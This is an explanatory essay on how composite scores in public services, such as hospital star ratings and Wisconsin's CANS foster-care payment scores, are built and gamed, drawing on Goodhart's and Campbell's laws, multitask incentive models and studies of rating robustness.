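# Composite Scores and Gaming in Public Services: Why Single Totals Are Manipulated and What Separate Indicators Change

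## What a composite score is and why measures fail once they count

A composite score is one number that an organisation makes by weighting and adding several separate measures. Public services use such scores to assess things that nobody can measure directly, such as how much care a foster child needs. A social worker can rate how the child sleeps, eats, learns and gets on with other people, the agency can turn the ratings into a total, and the total can determine what the foster family receives each month. Health regulators rate hospitals in much the same way, combining waiting times, death rates and patient surveys into a star rating.

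Each recorded item, such as the rating of the child's sleep, is an indicator. Indicators that concern one aspect of a case, such as health or safety, form a domain. Nearly every indicator is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the service is meant to achieve.

Agencies have good reasons for wanting one number. A company can judge itself by profit or share price, but public organisations pursue several social goals at once and, as Schuster argues in *Performance, not theatre*, have no ready measure of success. Reading every indicator for every case is slow, and *Methods to derive composite indicators used for quality and safety measurement* (McDonnell, Dullat and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people who face too many factors take mental shortcuts that may serve them badly. A total is quick to compute once the ratings exist. It makes unlike cases comparable, so a child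 who cannot sleep and a child who steals can both score 62. It also looks impartial because the same arithmetic applies to everyone, and to some extent it is. An official who must follow the total cannot easily move a friend's application up the pile, and a refused applicant can ask to see the sum. Programme managers often dislike fixed scoring because it limits their freedom to make exceptions, even to rules they designed themselves.

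### How a composite score is built

Whoever builds a composite score first chooses the indicators, often based on what data are available. *The problem with composite indicators* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2018) reports that 15 of the 57 measures behind the US government's hospital star rating concerned cardiovascular disease, so a hospital's rating depends heavily on its cardiovascular care.

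Minutes, percentages and survey answers cannot be added together, so the builder next converts each indicator to a common scale, often 0 to 100. One British rating of stroke care gives a hospital 100 points if its typical patient waits less than 30 minutes for clot-dissolving treatment, and 90 points if the wait is 30 to 40 minutes. Two hospitals with typical waits of 29:59 and 30:01 therefore score ten points apart. A sliding scale avoids this jump. On the one that Barclay and colleagues work through, a wait of 37 minutes earns 93 points.

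The next step is to choose the weights, which set how much each indicator counts in the sum. Suppose hospital A scores 93 for stroke treatment and 70 for patient experience, while hospital B scores 80 and 86. With 60% of the weight on stroke treatment, A gets 0.6 × 93 + 0.4 × 70 = 83.8 and B gets 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 86 = 82.4. If the weights are swapped, A drops to 79.2 and B rises to 83.6, so B overtakes A although neither hospital has changed. Saisana and Tarantola (2002), in a report for the European Commission's research centre, adopt a definition in which the parts of a composite indicator share no meaningful unit and there is no obvious way to weight them.

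Equal weights also need justification. NHS England used them for its patient experience score because it found no solid evidence for any others, but Barclay and colleagues argue that it had no solid evidence for equal weights either. An American patient safety composite once gave more weight to more common events, so pressure ulcers counted 18 times as much as hip fractures after surgery. The practical effect of such choices is less certain than critics sometimes imply. *Composite measures of quality of health care*, a survey of the methods, describes some studies in which hospital rankings change substantially with the method and others in which they barely change.

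Adding indicators together also lets a high value on one make up for a low value on another, which is called offsetting. In the example, A's quick stroke treatment offsets its low patient satisfaction. McDonnell and colleagues warn that a total can hide serious failings through offsetting. Offsetting can also lead staff to pursue whichever points are easiest to gain.

Last, the builder sets cut-offs, the scores at which a decision changes. If a hospital needs 83 for the top band, A qualifies under the first set of weights but not the second. Published accounts often give little information on how much a result depends on such choices. Among 325 publications that developed a healthcare composite, McDonnell and colleagues found that most explained well how they selected their indicators, but information on missing data and uncertainty was scarce.

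### Who keeps the record, and what hangs on it

Some composite scores describe clients. A member of staff, the assessor, interviews a family or a homeless person and rates the answers, and a formula adds up the ratings. Other scores describe organisations, and a regulator computes them largely from figures that a hospital or ambulance service reports about its own work. Clients usually gain by looking needier, while organisations usually gain by looking better. In both cases, someone with an interest in the result often keeps the record.

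Stakes are the money, place, rank or sanction that depends on a score. Where the stake is a payment, as for foster families or for the private insurers in Medicare, the American public health scheme for older people, recording a case as harder brings in more money, and extra points can raise the payment at many places on the scale. In a queue, such as the one for supported housing, the value of a score depends on everyone else's, so one inflated assessment pushes an honest one down the list. Eligibility for a poverty benefit is yes or no, so only the points near the cut-off matter, and manipulation should leave bunching, an unnatural pile-up of cases just on the favourable side. A public rank may involve no money, but managers' reputations and sometimes their jobs depend on it.

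### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The best-known warning about such stakes began as a remark about banking. In the early 1970s, central banks started trying to control inflation by targeting the quantity of money in the economy. Each country chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. That July, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, the Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart said that any statistical pattern economists observe "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls this "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

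Goodhart was describing real correlations that hold only under existing arrangements. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales may predict births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would still fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. Goodhart did not accuse anyone of cheating. McIntyre (2000), quoting a reference book, attributes the monetary breakdown to the ease with which financial institutions invent new kinds of asset, which is ordinary business.

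Most people know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on the spread of audit through British universities. Strathern wrote that audit there "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". According to FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, the sentence about measures and targets referred to examination performance. Strathern's wording is broader than Goodhart's and drops the qualifier "tend to". It doesn't explain why a measure decays, or how fast or how far.

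Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of pushing a measure further depends on the gap between the measure and the true goal, especially on how often that gap is extreme. They separate a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The strong form is more likely when the gap has a long tail, meaning that very large discrepancies are not especially rare.

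Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, independently reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s, and his version fits public services best. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes it in full. Campbell argued that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more pressure people will face to manipulate it, and the more likely it becomes that the indicator will "distort and corrupt" the very activities that officials use it to track. One of his examples was policing. Where officials judged forces by the share of crimes they solved, officers could put off recording a complaint until they had solved it, which made the figure misleading. Burglars caught in the act could also earn lighter sentences by confessing to a string of old burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed, so the measure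 distorted sentencing as well.

Campbell argued that the more a measure is used to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, though he described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. In Chicago, he observed, people distrusted the vote counts despite elaborate safeguards but trusted the census figures, which had few. Votes had always decided jobs and power, while little had depended on the census until recently. Campbell also assumed that using several indicators, all recognized as imperfect, would ease the problem, but noted that the management scholar V. F. Ridgway had doubted this in 1956.

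### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant split the general idea into four mechanisms. They differ in who, if anyone, causes the trouble.

Regressional failure can happen even when nobody misbehaves. In its simplest form, a score equals the true value plus random error, so choosing the highest scores selects for both genuine need and error in the applicant's favour. If need and error vary equally across housing applicants and both follow a bell curve, an applicant who scores 20 points above average is, on the best estimate, only 10 points needier than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest kind of failure to overcome, since a statistician can discount high scores by the right fraction, while Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both are right, because the discount corrects the estimate of need, but applying the same discount to everyone leaves the errors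 in the order of the queue.

In extremal failure, selection pushes cases into a range where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above its design speed, so its highest readings go with more damage than the earlier pattern would predict. Length of stay in a hospital might fail in the same way. A cut from nine days to six may reflect better care, but a cut to two may mean that patients are going home still sick.

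Causal failure comes from the authority's own intervention. Wind speed is a good guide to where to put windmills, but building enough windmills in one place will slow the wind. Likewise, a ministry might notice that good clinics hold many case conferences and order every clinic to hold more, without making the clinics any better.

Adversarial failure requires other people who have their own aims and know which number counts. The standard illustration is a story from colonial India, possibly apocryphal, in which the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. Gaming is adversarial failure, and it can work through any of the other three kinds. For instance, an applicant may ask for reassessment repeatedly until an error favors them.

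*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online response to an early version of the scheme, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that regressional failure is hardly what Goodhart had in mind. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves concede that their categories do not match what the original writers discussed. The scheme is still useful to an agency whose scores have stopped tracking need, because it shows that gaming is only one possible cause. Manheim and Garrabrant analyse one measure at a time for simplicity, but they remark that several measures together follow similar dynamics, which is a reason for caution about Campbell's favoured remedy of using several measures.

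### Gaming and ordinary error

Gaming means changing a record or a piece of work so that a score moves without a matching improvement or need. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes it as exploiting the difference between the reward system and the true goal. Gaming covers a wide range of conduct, much of it legal.

When managers judge an employment office by the number of people it places in work, its advisers may get better at matching people to vacancies, which is the honest improvement the measure is meant to encourage. They may also shift effort, dropping the training and follow-up that nobody counts. They may rearrange work, for example by crowding placements into the weeks before the count, which Schuster calls "storming". They may select clients, spending their time on people who would have found a job anyway. Campbell reported this from a real office, where judging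 staff by placements led them to neglect the people who most needed help. More seriously, advisers may bend an answer by recording a two-day trial as a job or, at the extreme, invent a placement.

The moral line across this range is harder to draw than the practical one. In an American experiment in Texarkana, private contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on a test, and they taught the pupils the answers to questions that would appear on it. Most observers thought this scandalous, but the contractors replied that the agreed goal was the score. When assessors score clients, the motive may even be kind. An assessor might record a child's moderate sleep problems as severe because they think the family deserves more support. The record is still wrong, and a family with a stricter assessor gets less.

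Many scores are wrong without any gaming. In *Performance indicators*, a report by a Royal Statistical Society working party, Bird, Cox and colleagues (2005) distinguish systematic variation in public service indicators, which arises when one hospital admits sicker patients than another, from random variation. The random part can be large. Barclay and colleagues cite simulations in which about 30% of American hospitals would change their star rating from one year to the next by chance alone.

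Both kinds of error exist whether or not anything depends on the score, but gaming responds to the stakes. It should increase when a payment or rank comes to depend on the score, cluster around cut-offs, and create a gap between the score and an independent measure that nobody has a reason to manipulate. None of these signs is conclusive. Scores can also rise after payments begin because assessors start asking questions they used to skip, and so record existing needs they had missed. That is better measurement, but it can be impossible to distinguish from exaggeration using the totals alone.

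## How one total draws effort to its easiest parts

A score can do harm even when everyone records it honestly, because people who know what counts spend more time on it and less on everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give the standard analysis in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, where they set out to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even where they could measure output well and staff would respond strongly to a bonus.

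"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) takes as its leading example a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills on the test. Earlier economic models could not capture this concern because they gave the worker a single task and considered only how much effort the worker would make.

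### A teacher with one tested task

Suppose a teacher puts effort *a* into basic skills, which a test measures, and effort *b* into reasoning, which no test captures. The strain of this effort on the teacher is ½(a² + b²) + 0.5ab. The squared terms make each further unit of effort more tiring than the last. The 0.5ab term makes effort on one task add to the strain of the other, so an afternoon of test drills leaves less energy for a class debate. Because the teacher cares about the pupils, each unit of either kind of effort is worth 2 to the teacher. The school adds a bonus of *s* for each unit of effort on basic skills.

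A teacher who weighs the burden of effort against its reward will increase each kind of effort until the two are equal for the last unit. For basic skills that means a + 0.5b = 2 + s, and for reasoning it means b + 0.5a = 2. Together these give a = 1.33 × (1 + s) and b = 1.33 − 0.67 × s, so each extra unit of bonus adds 1.33 units of work on basic skills and removes 0.67 units from reasoning. The last column of the table assumes that pupils gain 3 from each unit of work on basic skills and 6 from each unit on reasoning.

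| Bonus (s) | Effort on basic skills (a) | Effort on reasoning (b) | Cost of the effort to the teacher | Gain to the pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 12 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 4.67 | 12 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0 | 8.00 | 12 |

The teacher cares about reasoning as much as before but gives it up because drills make each hour of debate harder to fit in. Test results triple from the top row to the bottom row. The pupils gain nothing overall, since their loss in reasoning cancels their gain in basic skills. The burden of the teacher's effort also triples, and extra satisfaction from the work offsets only half of the increase. The best bonus in this example is zero, even though the test is perfectly accurate.

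That result depends on what the untested work is worth. If the school counts the pupils' gain plus the teacher's satisfaction from the work, minus the cost of the effort, the best bonus in this example equals the value of basic skills minus half the value of reasoning. The half comes from the 0.5 in the cost formula. With basic skills worth 3 and reasoning worth 6, the best bonus is zero. If reasoning is worth only 3, the best bonus is 1.5, and the school should accept that reasoning almost disappears. If reasoning is worth 8, the formula gives −1, which would mean paying teachers to lower their pupils' test results. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a worker can usually lower a result without effort, so a negative bonus would achieve little and the best practical bonus is again zero.

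Luck further weakens the case for a bonus. Test results depend partly on which pupils happen to arrive that year, and a teacher who dislikes an uncertain income will want higher pay to accept one. In the full formula, the school divides the bonus that would be best without luck by 1 + 0.75rσ², where *r* is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the luck. If rσ² is 2, a bonus of 1.5 falls to 0.6.

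If drilling arithmetic made reasoning easier to teach, the competition term would be negative, and a bonus for basic skills would raise both kinds of effort. Critics of test-based pay therefore have to show both that tests miss something and that tested and untested work compete for the same hours. Such competition seems likely in a full school day, but it needs to be checked with evidence from schools.

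Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result comes from a model of a homeowner and a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a job with no attention to detail is worthless. The contractor can shift attention freely between the two. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would lead the contractor to put all of it into finishing on time, so the best contract is a flat fee. Under a flat fee the contractor, who enjoys work up to a point, has no reason to favour either and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner wishes. They concede that there is a simpler explanation for why such contracts rarely reward punctuality, which is that homeowners keep changing the plans.

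Evidence from business fits the theory but does not prove it. The theory predicts weaker commissions for sales staff whom a firm employs itself, and American electronics firms were more likely to employ their own when they found it hard to measure what each salesperson had sold. In fast food, a franchise holder kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the manager of a near-identical company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit bonus. According to the theory, this is because the franchise holder owns the restaurant's long-term value and will look after it, whereas a salaried manager with a sales bonus might run it down. These are private firms, and other differences between owners and employees could produce the same pattern.

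Besides keeping pay incentives weak, a service can protect work it can't measure by splitting the job, so that one person does the measurable tasks under a strong incentive and someone else does the rest on a salary. A school might have different teachers for basic skills and for reasoning at different times of day. The service can also choose people who care more about the unmeasured work. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that a company may do best to appoint a manager who is biased towards the goal it measures less well, such as social impact. In the example above, a teacher whose inner motive is worth 3 for reasoning and 2 for basic skills responds to a bonus of 1 by giving 2 units of effort to each.

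The same equations that describe honest work also cover manipulation. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that the worker can manipulate the measure, wasting resources in the process. The employer should then set the bonus to balance that waste against the real work it encourages. For a suitable cost of manipulation, the best bonus is exactly what it would have been if luck, rather than manipulation, had affected the measure. So a score that is easy to manipulate should carry lower stakes, for much the same reason as a noisy one. In one real case, in 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils answers from the state's basic skills test to improve a performance rating.

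### Distortion

The teacher's test goes wrong because the actions that raise scores are a poor match for the actions that help pupils. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, calls this mismatch distortion and distinguishes it from risk, which is variation in the measure that the worker cannot control. Designers often have to accept more of one to reduce the other. A district's life expectancy is close to what a public health team cares about, so it has little distortion, but it changes for many reasons the team cannot influence. The number of leaflets the team hands out has almost no risk but a great deal of distortion.

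Baker measures distortion as the angle between two arrows, one showing how effort changes value and the other how it changes the measure. In the teacher's case, one more unit of effort on basic skills adds 3 to the pupils' gain and one more on reasoning adds 6, so the first arrow runs to the point (3, 6). The same units add 1 and 0 to the test result, so the second arrow runs to (1, 0). The angle between them is about 63 degrees. At zero degrees, whatever raises the measure raises value in the same proportions, and at 90 degrees a worker can raise the measure without adding any value.

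The angle limits how much of the achievable benefit a bonus can capture. In the simplest version of the model, the burden of each kind of effort is ½ × effort² and does not depend on the other kinds, the worker has no inner motive, and luck does not matter. The best possible bonus then captures a share equal to the square of the angle's cosine, which is 20% for the test. No bonus can recover the other 80%, because the test gives the teacher no reason to teach reasoning. A more precise test of basic skills would not help, since precision reduces risk but does not change the angle.

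Baker's framework suits composite scores well, because the weights in a composite determine where it directs effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention Baker's earlier result that an employer stuck with an accounting system that gives the wrong weights to different contributions to profit does best to weaken the incentives based on it. By the same reasoning, an agency that is unsure of its weights should attach less money to the total.

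### What adding up contributes

Adding indicators together lets points from one part of a job offset missing points in another, which changes what people do to raise a score. In an invented example, an assessor rates a child's need for support in three domains (safety, behaviour and health), each from 0 to 10. The true ratings are 3, 4 and 3, which total 10, but the family needs 14 to get support.

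The assessor wants the family to get it and is willing to add false points, but doing so takes effort and risks discovery. Effort and risk together come to 5 units for each false point in safety, where police and court files could contradict it. They come to 3 in health, because someone might ask for a doctor's letter, and 1 in behaviour, because the rating rests on the assessor's own impression of a conversation. The family is four points short. Adding all four would take 20 units in safety, 12 in health and 4 in behaviour, so the assessor adds them in behaviour and records 3, 8 and 3.

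A total is therefore about as easy to falsify as its easiest domain. If the agency made safety ten times harder to falsify, the easiest way to reach 14 would still take 4 units of effort. Protecting behaviour would help only until a false point there took more than 3 units. The assessor would then turn to health, and the four points would take 12 units until the agency protected health too. Requiring a minimum score in every domain would force the assessor to falsify the harder ones, but it would disadvantage families whose needs are all of one kind.

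Weights change how much effort it takes to raise the total. If the agency decides that health matters most and counts each health point double, a false health point still takes 3 units of effort but now adds two points to the total, so each added point takes only 1.5. The higher weight increases the reward for assessing health carefully and the reward for exaggerating it in the same proportion. In any domain, the effort needed to add one point to the total is the effort of a false point divided by the domain's weight, and anyone who knows the formula can work out where it is lowest. Staff can learn this without the algebra, because after a few dozen assessments they will know which answers move the total and which ones nobody checks.

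The assessor's response depends on how the stake varies with the score. A single cut-off gives the assessor a reason to raise a score to the line and no further. Suppose the cut-off is 14, getting a family over it is worth 4.5 units to the assessor, and each added point takes one unit of effort. The assessor will inflate the score of a family with a true total of 10, which needs four points, but not that of a family with a true total of 9, which needs five, even though their needs are almost the same. A family with a true total of 13 gets nothing if its assessor is stricter.

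If the agency instead pays for every point, there is no threshold at which to stop falsifying. At a payment worth 2 units per point, falsifying the behaviour score up to 10 is worthwhile, which raises the total from 10 to 16. At 4 units per point, doing the same with health is worthwhile too, and the total reaches 23. Only the safety score, which takes 5 units per point to falsify, still reflects the child's true condition.

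A hospital manager who needs four more points for a better rating can earn them by improving care or by falsifying the figures. If a real point takes 2 units of effort and a false one takes 1, the rating gives the manager no reason to choose the real one. No one will put more effort into a real point for the sake of the cut-off than the easiest false point in the composite would take, even in domains where falsification is impossible. Professional pride may still lead the manager to improve care, but the rating adds no further incentive.

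A hospital can sometimes raise its total by leaving an indicator blank, because several hospital ratings average whatever indicators remain. Hospital A in the earlier example scored 83.8 on stroke treatment and patient experience together, but it would get 93, its stroke score alone, if its patient experience figure were missing. Barclay and colleagues note that American hospitals that reported more domains had systematically worse star ratings. In 2015, 87% of specialty hospitals, which report fewer measures, got four or five stars, against 28% of all hospitals. Barclay and colleagues leave open whether specialty hospitals are really better or a general set of measures doesn't suit them. The figures don't show that any hospital withheld data on purpose, but a hospital that withheld a weak result would get a higher score under this formula.

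Offsetting would be good management if the weights matched the real worth of each domain and every point reflected a real change, because going after the easiest points would then produce the most benefit for a given effort. A clinic that can save ten lives with a vaccination drive or one life with a new scanner should run the vaccination drive first. The defence of composites depends on both conditions, but the weights rarely have solid evidence behind them, and high stakes give people a reason to produce points that reflect no real change.

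### What a reader of the total cannot see

In the invented case, the manager who approves the family's support sees only the total, 14. With three domains scored in whole points from 0 to 10, 90 different sets of ratings add up to 14. The assessor's ratings were 3, 8 and 3, but the same total could describe a child in serious danger at home whose behaviour and health give little cause for concern, or a child with moderate difficulties in all three domains. A manager who wants to know whether 14 is right cannot tell from the total which rating to check.

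A change over time is even harder to interpret. If the family scored 10 last year and 14 this year, the child's behaviour may have got worse. But a new assessor may have asked about things the old one skipped or scored more generously, or the assessor may have scored with the cut-off in mind. If the manager could see that behaviour had jumped from 4 to 8 while safety and health were unchanged, they could at least ask the child's teacher, who sees the child every day and gains nothing from the score. The teacher might well confirm the rating, because real troubles often come one at a time. When scores are bent, soft indicators tend to rise while hard ones stay flat, and a single total hides this pattern.

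A total can also hide real changes that offset each other. If the child's safety rating worsens from 3 to 7 while behaviour improves from 4 to 1 and health from 3 to 2, the total stays at 10. A manager who reads only totals would see a stable case.

Reporting by domain leaves the same problem within each domain, because a domain score is itself a total. Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2022), in *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification*, examined the star ratings that the US government published for 3,339 hospitals in 2021. The ratings combined 49 measures in five domains. The safety domain included both complications after hip and knee surgery and bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein. These appear largely unrelated, so a good result on one can hide a poor result on the other even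 in the domain score. When the researchers regrouped the measures so that those in each domain tended to rise and fall together, 31.9% of hospitals received a different number of stars.

### How far ranks move with the formula

If a total captured an organisation's quality, it should not matter much which of several sensible formulas the agency picked. Jacobs, Goddard and Smith (2005), economists at the University of York, tested this in *How robust are hospital ranks based on composite performance measures?* They used performance data for 117 acute hospitals in England, from a time when the government was giving each hospital a star rating. They first separated the variation in each indicator that hospitals could control from the variation they could not. They then built a composite from the indicators and recalculated it many times with random changes in the inputs, a method called Monte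 Carlo simulation, to see how much the ranking depended on chance. They also varied the weights and the rules for combining the indicators.

Random variation beyond the hospitals' control left considerable uncertainty in their scores. Changes to the weights and the combining rules also moved the ranks. Some hospitals could "jump almost half of the league table" after subtle changes, which is more than 50 places in a table of 117. These were the hospitals that moved furthest, so the finding is weaker evidence of how far a typical hospital would move.

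Jacobs, Goddard and Smith (2006), in *Public services*, extended the tests to data that followed organisations over several years, and to English local councils as well as hospitals. Councils had their own composite, the Comprehensive Performance Assessment. The three again varied the technical choices, and they examined whether yearly changes in rank reflected real improvement or random variation. They concluded that the judgements a designer has to make can significantly affect the score. According to the University of York's *Rankings of public services* (2007), a poor position could lead to a change of leadership, and the best performers could win greater freedom from central government.

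The American study gives a clearer idea of the typical effect because it covers far more hospitals and reports averages. In the 2021 ratings, four of the five domains had a weight of 22% each and the fifth had 12%. Giving all five a weight of 20% moved hospitals by an average of only 2.6 places in every hundred, but it changed the star rating of 24.5% of them. Many hospitals are so close to a boundary between two ratings that a small movement changes their rating.

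A different way of converting the measures to a common scale had a bigger effect. The official method scored each hospital by its distance from the average on each measure. The researchers used fixed standards instead. For time spent in the emergency department, for example, a hospital at the average of 151 minutes scored 0 on the official scale, which ran from −3 to +3. It scored 99 out of 100 on the new scale, which gave full marks for anything under 120 minutes and almost none for more than 600. Using fixed standards for every measure changed the ratings of 55.4% of hospitals.

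The choice of scale also changes hospitals' incentives. On the official scale, a hospital gains by being faster than the others, however fast they already are, so it always has a reason to speed up. On the fixed scale, a hospital at 151 minutes can gain only one more point by getting faster. Barclay and colleagues set the limit there deliberately, reasoning that a proper assessment needs some minimum time and that a rating should not push hospitals below it. The conversion to a common scale therefore sets the reward for each minute saved, just as the weights do.

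When the researchers varied all three choices at once in 10,000 simulations, an average of 51.8% of hospitals received a different rating from the official one. Among five-star hospitals, 39.2% lost their fifth star. Larger changes were much rarer. On average, 79% of hospitals with four or five stars kept four or five, so the ratings separated strong hospitals from weak ones reasonably well. But they did not reliably separate hospitals one star apart, which a cut-off needs to do.

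None of these tests looked for gaming, but they show that small changes can move an organisation near a boundary. If shifting a few percentage points of weight from one domain to another can change a quarter of the ratings, a hospital just below a boundary may also be able to cross it with a modest change in one set of records. A hospital can also seek a better rating by arguing for different weights, which Barclay and colleagues warned in their earlier essay "might allow almost any rank to be achieved". If it persuades the regulator to count its strongest domain more heavily, its score rises without it treating anyone better or falsifying anything.

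### When a composite is still the better choice

A composite can, however, reduce neglect, the problem in the teacher's example. A single raw target covers one part of the job and pulls effort away from the rest. Adding a measure of the other part can pull some of that effort back. Suppose the school finds a reasonable way to measure reasoning and pays a bonus of 1 for each unit of either kind of effort. The teacher then gives 2 units to each task, compared with 2.67 to basic skills and 0.67 to reasoning when only basic skills earn the bonus. The pupils' gain rises from 12 to 18. Offsetting does no damage here, because points on both measures reflect real gains.

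Baker's angle leads to the same conclusion. A composite that counts basic skills and reasoning equally points to (1, 1), only about 18 degrees away from what the pupils need. In the simple version of the model, the best bonus on that composite captures 90% of the achievable benefit, compared with 20% for the test alone. The composite is far better than the single target even though it weights the two skills equally when reasoning is worth twice as much. A fuller set of measures with rough weights can be better than a perfectly precise measure of one part of the job.

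But a measure of reasoning would probably rely on a colleague's judgement or a folder of pupils' work, which are easier to fake than a test. Suppose the teacher can also put effort into false evidence, which is as burdensome as real effort but doesn't benefit pupils. If one unit of faking adds one point to the composite, the share of the benefit the school can capture falls from 90% to 60%. If it adds two points, the share falls to 30%, and the best bonus drops from 4.5 per point with no faking to 1.5. At about 2.6 points per unit, the share is 20% and the composite is no better than the plain test, and above that it is worse.

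The comparison assumes that nobody can fake the test, but the teacher in Greenville did. If one unit of faking also added a point to the test, the test alone would capture only 10%. Whether to add indicators therefore depends on how much easier they are to falsify than the original target. Adding them is usually worthwhile if they are about as hard to falsify, but adding an easily falsified indicator to a target that is hard to falsify can make things worse. The more the stake depends on the total, the more people will exploit the easier indicator.

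The invented assessment shows the same tradeoff more simply. An agency could decide on safety alone, with a cut-off of 5, and ignore behaviour and health. The assessor would then need two false points at a cost of 10, compared with 4 to manipulate the total. The decision would be harder to manipulate, but it would miss a sick child in a safe home. An agency mainly worried about missing such children should prefer the total, provided that somebody checks the behaviour ratings.

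A composite covers more of the job only if its indicators do. Cardiovascular measures made up a large share of the American star ratings, for example, which gave hospitals seeking a higher rating a reason to favour heart patients over others. Barclay and colleagues list the flaws of composites and think designers can fix most of them through better data, published methods, justified weights and smoother scales. Those repairs address luck and poor design, but they do less to prevent gaming by people who understand the formula, and publishing the method makes the formula easier to understand.

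## Scores that set a payment: foster care and Medicare

In Wisconsin, a composite score helps to set foster parents' pay. The staff who fill it in know its formula well because they deal with those parents all the time. The score comes from the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment, which describes a child's difficulties and what is going well. The assessment has 104 items in eight domains (Saxena and Guha, 2023, *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*). The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' form for ages 5 to 21, *Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS)*, covers sleep, anger control, school attendance, running away and dozens of other matters. It also covers the adults, including how well the current caregiver supervises the child.

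The assessor rates each item from 0 to 3 according to the action it requires. A 0 means no action is needed, a 1 means staff should monitor the item, a 2 means action is needed, and a 3 means immediate or intensive action is needed. A therapist, a foster parent and a judge can all tell from a 2 for sleep that someone should address the child's sleep problem.

The academics who developed CANS wanted this kind of shared language and based the tool on a theory of communication. Saxena and Guha stress that it was meant to help people plan care, not to measure a quantity or predict an outcome. A care plan needs the individual ratings rather than their sum, because the sum doesn't show which problems to treat.

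### How Wisconsin turned ratings into pay

Wisconsin pays foster parents a basic monthly rate and may add two other payments. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Understanding the Uniform Foster Care Rate* (2026), a brochure for families, gives the basic rate for a child aged 5 to 11 as $495 a month in most licensed homes. A supplement covers emotional, behavioural and physical needs beyond what is typical for the child's age, and an exceptional payment covers needs that the first two don't meet. Together the three cannot exceed $2,000 a month. Foster parents with a level 1 licence, which is for relatives and others who already knew the child, get $384 and cannot receive either additional payment.

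CANS determines the supplement. The formula adds up the items rated 2 or 3, among those the state's form counts towards pay, and multiplies the result by a fixed rate. Suppose the rate is $25 and each qualifying item counts once. A foster family would receive $200 a month for a child with eight such items, and $250 if the assessor changed two more from 1 to 2. It is unclear from the form whether a 3 earns more than a 2, but a 1 earns nothing. Payment therefore depends on the distinction between watching a problem (1) and acting on it (2), on which two honest assessors could easily disagree.

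A version of Wisconsin's foster home regulations published by the Wisconsin Legislature defines an algorithm as "a composite score based on items demonstrated to be relevant to decision making". Besides setting payments, the state uses CANS ratings to recommend mental health services and to indicate which of five levels of foster home a child needs. Homes at higher levels have more training. A caseworker who changes a rating to raise the payment may therefore also change the treatment and the level of foster home recommended for the child.

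Extra payments make up much of what foster families receive. The Wisconsin Legislative Fiscal Bureau's *Foster Care and Kinship Care Rates and Cost to Continue Kinship Care* (2017) reports that in February 2017, 87% of payments statewide included a supplement and 74% included an exceptional payment. About three-quarters of the children lived in ordinary (level 2) homes, where payments averaged $843 a month and the basic rate made up less than half of that.

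The basic rate was also low, at about three-quarters of the average in neighbouring states, although the bureau warns that states divide their payments differently. A foster family received $5,040 a year in basic payments for a five-year-old, when the federal government estimated that a middle-income couple in the urban Midwest spent $12,420 a year on a child that age. The state never meant the basic rate to cover everything, but the bureau remarked that it might not be enough to attract and keep foster homes, given how many families received extra payments.

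### How the scores go up

Devansh Saxena, then a researcher at Marquette University, observed how staff handled these payments at a private non-profit agency that works under contract to the state and serves about 900 families and 1,300 children. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) reports on 55 meetings that Saxena attended between August 2019 and March 2020 and on interviews with 20 members of staff. Of the 20, 17 knew CANS as the "rate-setting tool" and 18 said that caseworkers manipulated it to produce higher payments.

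A proper assessment takes hours, because the caseworker should talk to teachers, relatives and others who know the child. Case managers at the agency handle about 20 cases each, and 14 interviewees said that high caseloads left time to interview only the foster parents. Foster parents know best how the child has behaved at home over the past 30 days, the period the assessment covers. But they also receive the money, and some exaggerate. The caseworker then has no second account to compare with theirs.

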